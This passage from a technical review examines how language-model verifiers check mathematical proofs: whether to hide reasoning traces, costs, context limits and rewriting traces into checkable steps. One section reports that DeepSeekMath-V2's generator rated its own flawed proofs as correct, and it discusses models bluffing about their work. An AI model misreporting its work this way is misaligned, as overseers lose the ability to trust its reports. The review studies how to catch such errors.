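Checking a reported fault is easier than finding one, and the team uses this to label new proofs automatically. The verifier writes several critiques of each proof, and the meta-verifier checks every critique that reports a problem. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the critiques with the lowest grade, the proof gets that grade. If it confirms none of the reported problems, the proof gets a grade of 1. The team discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this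 procedure replaced human labelling entirely.

For the hardest competition problems, the system checks each candidate proof 64 times and stops early if one passes every check. If each check had a 10% chance of catching a certain flaw and the checks were independent, all 64 would miss it only about 0.1% of the time. But a sound proof can also fail to pass every check. If each check had a 1% chance of raising a false objection, a sound proof would pass all 64 only 53% of the time.

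Repeated checks by one model are not really independent, because the model may miss the same flaws every time. When Shi and Jin used majority voting over many checks by Heimdall, its accuracy in checking solutions to the 2024 AIME rose from 94.5% to about 97.5% and then stopped improving. They attribute the remaining mistakes to a bias in the model that more checks could not remove.

DeepSeekMath-V2 still solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition with this method, according to mathematicians who assessed its highest-scoring proofs.

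### Why hiding the trace might help

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) claim in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* that a model judges its own work better when it can no longer see its earlier reasoning. Their claim concerns Aletheia, Google DeepMind's agent for research mathematics, whose generator, verifier and reviser all call the same underlying model. They based the design on their observation that when they separated the model's final output from its thinking tokens and added well-chosen prompts, the model recognised flaws it had missed while generating the solution.

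Feng and colleagues suggest two explanations. Training may have given the model an incentive to guess or bluff. Alternatively, a long trace may make a wrong solution look more probable than it should. For instance, if a model has written several pages that lead up to a false lemma, the lemma may seem to follow naturally.

Giving a fresh verifier both the solution and the trace could distinguish between these explanations. If the trace misleads the model, the verifier should start missing flaws again. If the model bluffs because it is acting as the solver, the verifier should do about as well as before, since its task is now to find faults. Feng and colleagues don't settle which explanation is right.

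Human graders gave Aletheia 95.07% on the advanced part of IMO-ProofBench, a set of 30 olympiad-level problems. It returned solutions to 29 and scored 98.3% on those. The previous best score was 65.7%, from an earlier version of Google's Deep Think, but Aletheia also had a stronger base model. A fairer comparison is with Deep Think on the same base model, and Aletheia beat that version at every level of compute tested.

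Aletheia returned solutions to fewer than 60% of the problems in FutureMath Basic, an internal set of PhD-level exercises. Just over 82% of those solutions were correct, so it solved roughly half of the set.

It is hard to tell how much of this comes from hiding the trace, because the scores are for the whole agent, and Aletheia also uses different prompts, revises its solutions and can decline to answer. Declining to answer cannot explain the 95.07%. The unanswered problem evidently counted as zero, since 98.3% on 29 problems works out to about 95% on 30. Declining does matter for the 82% on FutureMath, which leaves out more than 40% of the exercises.

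The QED team (An and colleagues) reports a similar problem, which it calls context contamination. When one session both writes and checks a proof, the model tends to accept its own argument. The team's earliest systems used separate calls to the same model, so the verifier couldn't see the prover's context. The verifier still often missed subtle flaws, and the team attributes this to reasoning tendencies it shared with the prover. If they are right, a fresh context removes only part of the bias.

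But they give no counts for those early attempts, and their later results look different. In the main experiment, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex agent served as both prover and verifier, with separate contexts and more structured checks. The verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts in the relevant fields accepted all 17, so using the same model for both roles led to no known false positives here.

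With only 17 cases, the true error rate among accepted proofs could be as high as 16% at the 95% confidence level, even if the cases were independent. The result also doesn't show how many of the 197 rejected candidates were sound.

DeepSeekMath-V2 provides some evidence for the bluffing explanation. When its developers asked the proof generator to write and assess a proof in one response, it tended to claim that the proof was correct even when the separate verifier could easily find flaws. After they trained the generator with a reward for accurate self-assessment, the proofs it graded highest were significantly better than its average proof. The self-assessment still came straight after the proof in the same response, so a fresh context cannot explain the improvement. But the developers' own verifier, not human experts, graded the proofs.

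### The same verifier with and without the trace

To isolate the effect of the trace, researchers need to give one verifier the same problems twice, once with the traces and once without. Zou and colleagues did something like this with an older PRM, which performed only slightly better with the final solutions. Shi and Jin removed the traces from Heimdall's input to keep the prompt "clean and short" and did not compare this with leaving them in. Heimdall's high accuracy shows that a verifier can judge answers well from solutions alone, but not whether the traces would have helped.

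The closest match is an experiment by Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model as a discriminative verifier, using responses from ten reasoning models with the traces removed. They used its scores to choose among many attempts at a problem. One method picks the highest-scoring attempt, and two others combine the scores with a vote among the answers. In an appendix, they trained and ran the same design with the traces left in, and accuracy fell for all three methods.

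This comparison is controlled but covers a narrow case, because the verifier is small and was trained only on labels for final answers. It may have done worse with the traces because they misled it, or because a small model struggles with very long inputs. It was also not a strong judge even without the traces. On AIME 2025, the attempt it scored highest out of 32 was then right 60.8% of the time, while a majority vote was right 66.6%.

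Li and Zhu (2026), in *HSRM*, tested a verifier that reads the solver's hidden states, the vectors the solver computes internally as it writes, instead of text. Using two small Qwen3 models on MATH-500, they compared reading the states from the whole output with reading only those from after the trace. The ranking score in the table is the chance that the verifier ranks a correct attempt above an incorrect one at the same problem, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

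| Solver | Hidden states read | Ranking score | Accuracy when choosing among 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | trace and solution | 0.669 | 82.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | solution only | 0.736 | 83.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | trace and solution | 0.672 | 86.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | solution only | 0.884 | 87.0% |

Ignoring the trace improved the ranking considerably, but the accuracy of the chosen attempts barely changed. Li and Zhu suggest that a hidden state in the middle of a trace may reflect a wrong hypothesis that the solver later abandons, like model A's guess of 32. But the solver uses the trace to compute the later states, so they can contain information from it. This is a poor test of hiding the trace, because the verifier that read only those states still had indirect access to it.

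A fourth experiment had more mixed results. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026), ten language models judged answers with and without the trace. The table shows results for four of these judges on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. Qwen3-8B wrote the answers and got 23.2% of them right. The figures are percentages of all the answers.

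| Judge | Wrongly accepted, answer only | Wrongly accepted, with trace | Wrongly rejected, answer only | Wrongly rejected, with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 38.2 | 65.8 | 3.6 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 23.4 | 22.0 | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34.6 | 18.0 | 2.0 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.0 | 5.8 | 2.2 | 10.2 |

The trace made Qwen3-8B accept far more wrong answers. It made DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accept far fewer, but they also rejected more right ones. When the traces came from DeepSeek-V3.1, a stronger solver, all the judges, including the strong ones, became more likely to accept wrong answers.

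High agreement with the correct labels can also be misleading. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, seeing the trace raised Qwen3-8B's agreement from 75.2% to 94.6%. But 94% of the answers were correct and Qwen3-8B accepted 99% of them, so it did hardly better than a judge that accepts everything.

Tu and colleagues compared giving a judge the trace with giving it only a bare answer, which leaves almost nothing to check. A proof verifier without the trace still has a full solution to read, so the trace would add less to a proof. Even so, their results are evidence against the idea that traces only mislead.

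None of these experiments tests a strong generative verifier on the same proofs with and without their traces and compares its verdicts with those of experts. Such a test should also include proofs padded with irrelevant text as long as the traces, to separate the effect of a trace's content from that of its length. Until someone runs it, the evidence for hiding traces from proof verifiers is mostly developers' reports of what worked for them, along with some experiments on small models, and I would call it suggestive.

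### What still gets past the verifier

Without the trace, the verifier still sees a polished explanation, which can mislead it. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tests this with 14 models that judge answers to questions involving images. When a wrong answer came with a plain but plausible explanation, the judges' rejection rate fell by 12.7 percentage points on average. Explanations written deliberately to persuade had about the same effect. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, instead rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations.

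One response is to make the verifier spell out the details that a proof skips. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, has an agent split a proof into steps and try to expand each one. For a step that claims a_i, the agent has to show that

Γ_i ∪ Σ_i ⊢ a_i,

which means that the claim follows from two sets of statements, together with routine background rules. Γ_i contains statements from the proof itself that apply at that point, and Σ_i contains results from outside the proof. The agent has to support every outside result with a proof or a precise source.

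Each step starts as open. The agent marks it verified if the expansion works, or flawed if it can point to a specific error, and it double-checks any flaw before rejecting the proof. It accepts the proof only when every step is verified. If five consecutive rounds bring no progress, it rejects the proof even though it has found no error.

Sun tested the method on 21 AI-written proofs from the FirstProof challenge, a set of research-level problems. Human experts had judged 11 valid and 10 invalid. A verifier got credit for rejecting an invalid proof only if it also identified a faulty step. The figures are averages over three runs.

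| Method | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Invalid proofs rejected (of 10) | Total correct (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 8.33 | 7.67 | 16 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof | 7.33 | 8 | 15.33 |
| Codex 5.4, sentence by sentence | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Codex 5.4, strict step-level method | 8 | 10 | 18 |

The strict method ties with the sentence-by-sentence version, catching one more invalid proof and rejecting one more valid one, although Sun says it significantly outperforms all the baselines. That difference may be worthwhile for someone who badly wants to avoid false positives, but one proof each way is not much evidence that the extra structure helps. Most of the improvement over judging the whole proof at once comes from checking it sentence by sentence.

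All three baselines accepted 7A, an invalid proof written by Aletheia. Aletheia keeps revising until its own verifier approves a solution or it runs out of attempts, so 7A had probably passed a similar check before. According to Sun, the baselines accepted such proofs because the false mathematical claims in them looked rigorous and concerned topics the model did not know well.

The strict method's three wrong rejections involved conventions that the proofs left unstated. In two of them, the proof inverted diagonal entries of a matrix that the problem described only as positive semi-definite. Such a matrix can have zeros on its diagonal, and zero has no inverse. Experts in the field assume that the entries are positive, so they saw no error. A trace might have mentioned the assumption, but the proof would still have left it out. Whether this is a mistake by the verifier or a small gap in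 the proof depends on the proof's intended readers.

The FirstProof material is public, so the models may have seen some of it in training. Sun discarded runs whose logs showed direct exposure to it. But Gemini 3.1 Pro got all 21 cases right when Sun asked it only to find flaws or nontrivial gaps, and Sun suspects leaked material may be the reason. Sun also warns that the strict method can still go wrong when the agent oversimplifies how a complicated theorem from the web applies.

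Any verifier that reads only the solution is weak at checking references, because the text alone may not reveal that a cited theorem is wrong or misquoted. Feng and colleagues found that one of Aletheia's outputs cited a real 1976 paper for a "classical result" that the paper does not contain. QED checks citations separately because its developers found such errors in a high percentage of citations in research-level proofs, even from strong models.

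Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Danus*, describe similar slips in a system where several agents work on one research problem in parallel. Each time an agent submits a claim with a proof, a fresh instance of the verifier checks it and keeps no memory of it afterwards. The verifier can look up earlier claims that have passed, but it doesn't see how the agent found the proof. They report essentially no false positives on the problems they tested. In the rare exceptions, the verifier either missed a few skipped steps or relied on a cited source that was wrong.

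Even rare errors can matter in a large project. One Danus project accumulated 3,157 verified claims, so a false-positive rate of one in a thousand would mean about three of them were false. When someone discovers that a claim is false, the system removes it and everything that depends on it.

Even if every claim is true, the finished paper can be wrong. To turn separate claims into continuous prose, the writing agent compresses arguments and adds connecting steps that the verifier has not checked. For example, two results may almost fit together but differ in one condition. Danus therefore sends the finished paper back through the verifier and revises it until it passes.

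## Cost and context length

DeepSeekMath-V2 checks a candidate proof up to 64 times, and a large Danus project needs thousands of checks. So many checks are practical partly because each one reads only a proof. The thinking trace behind the proof is usually much longer and may not fit in the verifier's context window, the most text it can process at once.

### How long traces are

Luo and Chen (2026), in *DoubtLess*, measured the traces of Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, on seven benchmarks.

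| Benchmark | Accuracy (%) | Mean trace length (tokens) | Share of trace after the correct answer first appears (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 2023 | 96.7 | 6,130 | 68 |
| AIME 2024 | 81.1 | 12,152 | 36 |
| AIME 2025 | 72.2 | 15,606 | 37 |
| HMMT February 2025 | 53.3 | 16,817 | 55 |
| OlympiadBench | 70.7 | 12,246 | 85 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 68.7 | 7,354 | 50 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.3 | 11,511 | not measured |

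On the first four benchmarks, all mathematics competitions, traces get longer as accuracy falls. Trace length varies more within one competition than between competitions. Qwen3-32B solved one AIME 2025 problem in all three runs, using 3,163 tokens on average, but on another problem it hit the 32,768-token limit every time. It hit the limit in 13% of all AIME 2025 runs. A trace that stops at the limit has no final solution, so a verifier that reads only solutions has nothing to check.

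Trace length is a poor guide to difficulty on less familiar problems. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) found that trace length no longer tracks complexity when problems differ from the training data. On visual puzzles, *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) found only a weak correlation (0.16 to 0.30) between the length of five models' traces and the time people needed.

Models also differ in how much they write. Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, tested seven families of newer models on 113 mostly unsolved problems and found that their reasoning efficiency varied substantially.

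Luo and Chen count only the tokens in the trace, so their figures do not show how long final solutions are. The solution to the circle problem has about 110 words, but a research-level proof can fill many pages.

A model can write much of its trace after it has found the answer. One AIME problem asks for the sum of all bases b > 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. Since 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56, b + 7 must divide 56. This leaves b = 21 and b = 49, which sum to 70. In one run, Qwen3-32B reached 70 after about 1,000 tokens and then wrote another 2,369, many of them rechecking the divisors of 56.

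The shares in the table come only from runs with correct answers. A program located the answer's first appearance by searching for the correct value, which can also turn up by chance. The 85% for OlympiadBench is based on only 21 runs, so I would not rely on it much.

A verifier can't skip everything after the first correct answer, because the correct answer is usually unknown. Later checks can also fix errors. In one run, the model wrongly excluded a root of a quadratic equation, then restored it in a later check before giving its final answer.

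Luo and Chen's method, DoubtLess, tries to shorten the trace while the model is writing it. A much smaller model reads the trace so far under two instructions, one to be brief and one to double-check everything. The method then changes the large model's scores for the possible next tokens to

z = z_base + α(z_brief − z_verbose).

Here z_base contains the large model's scores, z_brief and z_verbose contain the small model's scores under the two instructions, and α sets the strength of the adjustment. Once an answer has appeared, the adjustment makes words that start another check less likely. It removed 31% of the thinking tokens across the seven benchmarks, so any verifier that reads the traces would have that much less to read. Accuracy fell by 0.9 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 2.8 to a gain of 1.0, so a small loss is possible.

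### What each check costs

A verifier that reads L tokens and writes W tokens costs about

c_in · L + c_out · W,

where c_in and c_out are the costs per token. Writing usually costs more per token because a model can read many tokens in parallel but has to write them one after another. When a server works on one problem at a time, it has to load all 65.5 GB of Qwen3-32B's weights for every token it writes.

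The cost of reading also rises faster than the length of the text because of attention, the mechanism that lets each token draw on earlier ones. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives the common rule that doubling the context quadruples the resources a standard model needs. That is true of attention, but the rest of the computation only doubles. A standard model with N parameters, n layers and width d needs roughly

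2NL + 2ndL²

arithmetic operations to read L tokens, and the second term is attention. *Qwen2.5 Math 7B SHARP Step*, a PRM with about 7.6 billion parameters, has 28 layers and a width of 3,584. For a model of this size, attention adds about 1% to the computation at 1,000 tokens and 26% at 20,000. Reading 20 times as much text therefore takes about 25 times as much computation. Attention becomes the larger term only at around 76,000 tokens.

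A discriminative PRM generates no text, so it uses compute only to read its input. Qwen's code for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B puts a marker after each step and gets a score at every marker from a single pass. In the model card's example, one pass gives the four steps of a short solution scores of 1.0, 0.19, 0.98 and 1.0.

A generative verifier that critiques each step in a separate call can cost far more. Suppose a 20,000-token trace has 100 steps of 200 tokens, and each call rereads everything up to the step it judges. Together, the calls read

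200 · (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 1.01 million tokens,

about 50 times the length of the trace. If each critique has 300 tokens, the verifier also writes 30,000 tokens, more than the trace itself contains. For a 1,000-token solution with five steps, the same procedure reads 3,000 tokens and writes 1,500.

### A worked example with 64 candidates

Suppose a solver makes 64 attempts at a problem, and a verifier checks each attempt 8 times, reading the whole text once per check. Assume that every trace has 20,000 tokens and every final or condensed solution has 1,000. The table leaves out the problem statement, the instructions and the critiques. It counts tokens the summariser writes and tokens it reads equally.

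| Text the verifier reads | Calculation | Total (millions of tokens) | Total if reused tokens cost a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces | 64 × 20,000 × 8 | 10.24 | 2.18 |
| The solver's own final solutions | 64 × 1,000 × 8 | 0.512 | 0.109 |
| Condensed solutions | 64 × 20,000 to read the traces, 64 × 1,000 to write the condensed solutions, 64 × 1,000 × 8 to check them | 1.86 | 1.45 |

Condensing the traces uses far fewer tokens than checking them eight times, but more than three times as many as checking the solver's own solutions. The summariser's reading accounts for 1.28 million of the 1.86 million tokens.

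Writing critiques narrows the gap in cost between checking traces and checking solutions. If each critique has 2,000 tokens, the verifier writes 1.02 million tokens over 512 checks, whether it reads traces or solutions. If writing a token costs five times as much as reading one, checking the traces costs as much as reading 15.4 million tokens, and checking the solutions as much as reading 5.6 million. The difference is less than threefold, compared with twentyfold for reading alone. It would widen again if the verifier wrote longer critiques of longer texts.

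The last column of the table shows the effect of prompt caching. When several requests begin with the same text, the server can store the model's internal state for that text and reuse it. The column assumes that reused text is billed at one-tenth of the normal price, though each provider sets its own rate. Traces still cost 20 times as much to read as solutions, but condensing them now saves only a third of the cost of checking them. If reuse were free, condensing the traces would cost more than reading them, at 1.41 million tokens against 1.28 million.

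Caching works only when the shared text comes first, so a developer who varies the instructions between checks has to put them after the trace. Caching doesn't eliminate all the extra computation a long trace requires, because each new token of the critique still attends to the entire trace. A verifier that must judge the solution without the trace can't reuse the solver's cache, because the cached state for the solution depends on the trace.

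Wu and colleagues saved compute on AIME 2025 by checking the solver's final solutions rather than its thinking traces. With 8 solutions per problem and 16 checks of each, a vote weighted by the verdicts was right 68.0% of the time. Using 64 solutions and 64 checks of each raised this to 73.3% but took 32 times as many checks. The accuracy of a plain majority vote also rose, from 63.8% to 66.6%, so some of the gain came from the extra solutions. If the verifier had read 20,000-token traces instead, the larger setting would have required reading about 82 million tokens per problem.

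### When the trace does not fit

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM reportedly accepts about 4,000 tokens, but Qwen's model card for the 7B version gives no limit. The number probably comes from its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. SHARP Step, which another team built on the same base model, has a listed maximum of 4,096 positions. Developers can raise such a limit by changing how a model encodes positions. This change gave *Qwen2.5-Math-7B-RoPE-300k* (2025), a variant of a closely related model, a window of 32,000 tokens instead of 4,000.

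A problem and a 1,000-token solution fit easily within a 4,096-token limit, but the average trace on any of the seven benchmarks above does not. The average DeltaBench trace, at 4,418 tokens, is also slightly too long. A model may still produce scores beyond its limit, but there is little reason to trust them because it was never trained on inputs that long. This could explain part of the Qwen PRMs' poor results on DeltaBench, although the PRMs' scores there depended less on length than the critics' scores did.

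A larger context window doesn't guarantee good judgment either. *LongRM* (2025) found that generative reward models were mostly accurate below 1,000 tokens but much less accurate at 4,000. The test used questions about documents, so the drop may differ for reasoning traces.

If a trace is too long, a developer can truncate it. Cutting off the end may remove the answer, while cutting off the beginning removes definitions and early results. A developer can instead use a sliding window that follows the step under review. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) does this for logs of AI agents, with a limit of 8,192 tokens. It drops the oldest steps until the rest fits, but always keeps the task description and the current step. A developer can also divide the trace into chunks and check each one separately, including a copy of the problem each time.

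All of these methods have trouble when a step depends on a much earlier one. In the circle example, model A adds 15 new regions to the 16 it found for five points. If it had derived the 16 about 6,000 tokens earlier, a verifier with a 4,000-token window would see the number but not its derivation. A verifier that accepts numbers without a derivation would also accept a wrong count, while one that requires a derivation would reject this correct step. Similarly, if the model mistakenly uses a claim it withdrew much earlier, the verifier may not see the withdrawal.

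Overlapping chunks help the verifier check a step against an earlier one it depends on only if the two are close enough to fall in the same chunk. If the verifier has room for 3,500 tokens of trace at a time, a 20,000-token trace needs 6 chunks without overlap, or 11 if each overlaps the previous one by half. The developer can also add a list of earlier results to each chunk, but a model has to write that list, and any mistakes in it can mislead the verifier.

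### Starting with cheap checks

The system in *Solve-Detect-Verify* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2025) stops the solver early and runs compute-intensive checks only when lighter ones disagree. When the solver writes a hesitation word such as "hmm", the system pauses it and prompts it to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether its solution is complete. If the solver gives "Yes" a higher probability than "No", the system stops it. This prompt takes little compute because the system can reuse over 90% of the text already in the solver's cache.

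A generative verifier called FlexiVe then reads the reasoning so far and makes k fast checks, each giving a verdict with very little written reasoning. The system computes the agreement ratio

R = max_i a_i / k,

where a_i is the number of checks that gave verdict i. If R reaches a set threshold, the system accepts the most common verdict. Otherwise, it runs k/8 slow checks with full written reasoning, or one slow check if k is below 8. If FlexiVe finds an error, the solver uses the critique to write one new solution, and the system accepts that solution without checking it.

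Fast checks, which leave out the written reasoning, produce 27 to 40 times less output than slow checks, which include it. In an initial test, leaving out the reasoning also reduced precision in finding errors to between 39% and 56%, so Zhong and colleagues trained FlexiVe to make its fast checks more reliable. If a slow check produces 30 times as much output as a fast one, running eight fast checks and adding a slow check in a quarter of cases produces about half as much output on average as running one slow check every time.

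The researchers compared their system with its solver, a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, working alone. On CNMO, a set of Chinese olympiad problems, stopping early without verification cut the output to 43% of the solver's usual tokens, but accuracy fell from 55.5% to 44.4%. Adding FlexiVe with eight fast checks brought accuracy back to 55.5%, at 80% of the usual tokens. On AIME 2024, the same setup raised accuracy from 56.6% to 73.3%, or five more problems out of 30, with 96% of the tokens. On AIME 2025, accuracy rose from 43.3% to 50.0%, or two more problems out of 30.

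These counts include only output tokens. Without caching, eight fast checks of a 20,000-token trace also use 160,000 input tokens, which could cancel the saving for a developer who pays for input.

Fast checks can also agree on the wrong verdict, and then the slow checks never run. On ProcessBench, FlexiVe reached an average F1 of 80.8 with 128 fast checks and slow checks where needed, compared with 86.3 when it used 64 slow checks every time.

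### The cost of human labels

Wu and colleagues call the cost of having people label long traces prohibitive, but do not give hours or prices. A 20,000-token trace contains about 15,000 words, which take an hour to read at 250 words a minute. A 1,000-token solution takes three minutes. The team collected more than 40,000 expert annotations of condensed solutions. By this estimate, reading that many solutions would take about 2,000 hours, while reading the full traces would take 40,000 hours, or roughly 20 years of full-time work for one person. Checking the mathematics would take longer. DeltaBench, whose annotators read full traces, contains only 1,236 traces.

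Wu and colleagues also tried to have experts label the solutions that would improve the verifier most. The verifier checked each condensed solution N times, each time predicting the first wrong step or that there was none. Its consistency was the share of checks that gave the most common prediction. For example, if five of eight checks predict no error, two predict step 3 and one predicts step 4, the consistency is 5/8. Experts mainly labelled solutions with low consistency, plus a small sample with high consistency to catch confident mistakes. The team then retrained the verifier on the new labels and repeated the process.

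Human time also limits how well developers can measure a verifier's mistakes. When Wu and colleagues ran their verifier on 674,000 solutions from the DeepSeek-R1 dataset, it flagged 53,700 of them. Experts reviewed 50 of the flagged solutions and found six wrongly flagged, so the true share of wrong flags could plausibly be between about 5% and 24%.

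## Rewriting the reasoning into a form that can be checked

Rewriting a trace before checking it can be worth the extra work if the final solution leaves out too much to be checked. Wu and colleagues first tried to build their process verifier, OPV, on the final solutions that models write after their traces. These solutions omitted crucial intermediate steps, and changing the prompts did not fix this, so the team had a second model rewrite the traces.

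Rewriting the reasoning into a form that can be checked is meant to catch false positives that a check of the final answer lets through. *RedStar* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) relied on such an answer check to build an early training set of a million long traces. It had the reasoning model QwQ attempt each mathematics problem repeatedly and kept the attempts whose answers matched the official ones.

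### How OPV works

DeepSeek-V3 condenses the trace into a sequence of steps, usually 5 to 15. For model A in the circle example, these steps should leave out the guess of 32 and keep the count of chords and crossings.

The verifier π then reads the problem P and the condensed solution S, which has steps s₀, …, s_{n−1}, and produces

(Ê, ℓ̂) ~ π(· | P, S), with ℓ̂ ∈ {−1, 0, …, n − 1}.

Here ℓ̂ is the predicted first-error label, with −1 for no error, and Ê is a written explanation.

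The team chose which solutions the experts would label mainly by how consistent the verifier's verdicts were over repeated checks. In the first stage, 80% of the labelling budget went to solutions with a consistency below 0.25, meaning that no verdict got a quarter of the votes. The threshold rose to 0.5 in the second stage. The other 20% went to solutions on which the verdicts mostly agreed.

Three experts read each solution. The team kept the label only if all three found the solution sound, or if at least two found an error within the same two-step window. The team told the experts to let a flaw pass if two or three sentences would fix it. A label of −1 therefore means a solution is sound apart from easily fixed flaws, which is a looser standard than DeepSeekMath-V2's top grade for complete and rigorous proofs.

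The team fine-tuned the verifier on critiques that named the same step as the experts, then trained it further by reinforcement learning. If ℓ* is the experts' label, the reward is

R(ℓ̂, ℓ*) = −1 if exactly one of ℓ̂ and ℓ* is −1, and
R(ℓ̂, ℓ*) = λ^|ℓ̂ − ℓ*| otherwise,

with λ between 0 and 1. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the first error is in step 3. Naming step 3 earns 1, step 4 earns 0.5 and step 6 earns 0.125, while passing the solution as correct earns −1. The decay gives the verifier something to learn from on hard solutions, where it would rarely name the exact step. However, the verifier also earns a little for objecting to a perfectly good step, as long as the solution has an error somewhere else.

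### What OPV's scores measure

OPV-Bench is a held-out set of about 2,200 condensed solutions, roughly half of them sound. The table shows results, in per cent, for verifiers that did not see a reference solution. Each verdict is the majority vote of eight runs.

| Verifier | Accuracy: is there an error? | F1: is there an error? | F1: which step is wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPV | 83.1 | 83.1 | 74.7 |
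| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 75.2 | 76.3 | 67.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, from which the team trained OPV | 69.4 | 75.5 | 71.1 |
| Accepting every solution (calculated) | 51 | 67 | 67 |

F1 combines precision and recall on the sound solutions, so a verifier that accepts everything scores about 67. The 83.1 and 76.3 that Wu and colleagues highlight are for the easier task of detecting whether a solution contains any error. When the verifier must also correctly identify the step containing the error, OPV's F1 drops to 74.7, and Qwen3-Max-Preview does no better than accepting everything. OPV leads by about 8 points in accuracy, which is substantial on a set of this size.

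DeepSeek-V3 rewrote every solution in OPV-Bench into a condensed form before any verifier saw it. The benchmark therefore compares verifiers only on condensed text and can't show whether that text is easier to check than a raw trace. OPV also had an advantage over the other verifiers because it was trained on DeepSeek-V3's rewrites.

Two other OPV results do not test condensation either, because OPV read the solvers' own final solutions both for the 7.0% estimate of false positives and for choosing answers on AIME 2025. The paper's abstract reports that OPV raised AIME accuracy from 55.2% to 73.3%, but 55.2% is the accuracy of a single attempt. OPV's gain over a plain majority vote was 6.7 points.

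These results suggest that OPV can work without DeepSeek-V3 once it is trained. Wu and colleagues think this is because their labels tolerate small gaps. That weakens the case for condensing traces when the verifier runs, though the rewrites may still have been useful as training data.

### When the rewriter changes the argument

Wu and colleagues call the condensed solution a faithful proxy for the reasoning in the trace, but they do not report testing how often the rewriter fixes errors or introduces them.

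The published prompt encourages DeepSeek-V3 to repair the text it rewrites. It calls the text a "standard solution", which implies that the text is correct, and asks for a version with no logical gaps. It also forbids adding anything that is not in the original, so the model can't follow both instructions if the original has a gap.

One of the team's case studies shows how little a repair might take. The problem is to find the minimum of

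P = (a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴)(1/a⁴ + 1/b⁴ + 1/c⁴)

for positive a, b and c with a + b ≤ c. The solver assumed by symmetry that a = b, found the correct answer of 297/8, and then asserted without proof that every other ratio of a to b gives a larger value. OPV flagged the assumption, but it was reading the solver's own solution.

A rewriter could have supplied the missing proof in a few lines. Let u = c⁴(1/a⁴ + 1/b⁴). Since ab ≤ c²/4, u is at least 32. Multiplying out P and using (a⁴ + b⁴)(1/a⁴ + 1/b⁴) ≥ 4 gives

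P ≥ 5 + u + 4/u.

For u ≥ 32, the right-hand side is smallest at u = 32, where it equals 297/8. A verifier should accept this version, although the solver never gave the argument. Model B in the circle example is a more extreme case. It only recalls the answer 31 in its trace, so a rewriter required to leave no gaps would have to invent the entire derivation.

Wu and colleagues report six solutions that experts found OPV had wrongly flagged. In two of them, the solver had introduced logical gaps when writing up a correct solution. Wu and colleagues take this as a reason to use a separate rewriter. But a separate rewriter can also leave out a necessary step, and nobody has measured how often DeepSeek-V3 does.

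Researchers could measure repairs by planting errors. They would take a trace with a sound argument, change a step that the answer depends on, and carry the change through the later steps so that the trace stays consistent. The repair rate, ρ, is the share of planted errors that the rewriter removes without reporting the change. Researchers could also use DeltaBench's traces, in which experts have already marked the faulty sections, if they exclude errors that the solver itself corrected.

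Introduced faults are simpler to measure, because if the argument in a trace is sound, any fault in the condensed solution must come from the rewriter. The share of sound arguments that come out faulty is κ. On iGSM, the synthetic school problems, a program could find both rates without human readers if the rewriter kept to the program's notation. Comparing final answers would miss most repairs, since a repaired argument usually ends in the same answer as the original.

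These rates would show how well the whole system works, and not just the verifier. Suppose the verifier rejects a share d of faulty condensed solutions and accepts a share a of sound ones. If it treats repaired solutions like any other sound solutions, and solutions with introduced faults like any other faulty ones, then

faulty traces rejected = (1 − ρ)d + ρ(1 − a),
sound traces accepted = (1 − κ)a + κ(1 − d).

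OPV's scores on OPV-Bench imply that it rejects about 85% of faulty arguments (d = 0.85) and accepts about 81% of sound ones (a = 0.81). If the rewriter repaired 10% of faulty arguments and introduced errors into 5% of sound ones, the rewriter and OPV together would reject 78% of faulty traces and accept 78% of sound ones. These two rewriting error rates are hypothetical, but with any similar rates, OPV-Bench would overstate how well the system judges traces.

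A developer without labelled traces could still look for problems with the rewriter by condensing the same trace several times. If the verdict varies more between condensed solutions than between repeated checks of the same one, the rewriter is affecting the result.

### Steps that a program can run

A rewriter has less freedom if it must write in a formal language. *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that translates reasoning into typed steps, which a program can partly check. A "compute" step contains an expression to evaluate, an "assume" step states a premise, a "deduce" step draws an inference from named premises, and a "conclude" step gives the answer.

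In the circle example, the final sum would become a compute step such as total = 1 + 15 + 15, and the program would recalculate it. The claim that every four points give one crossing would become a deduce step. The program cannot evaluate that claim, so a language model judges whether it follows from the stated premises. The program also checks that no step relies on a later one.

Zhong and colleagues worried that the translator would hide the solver's mistakes. If a trace breaks one of the problem's conditions, the translator might omit that condition to make the result consistent. Their system therefore translates in two stages. One model reads only the problem and lists its facts, assumptions and constraints. Another then translates the reasoning using that list.

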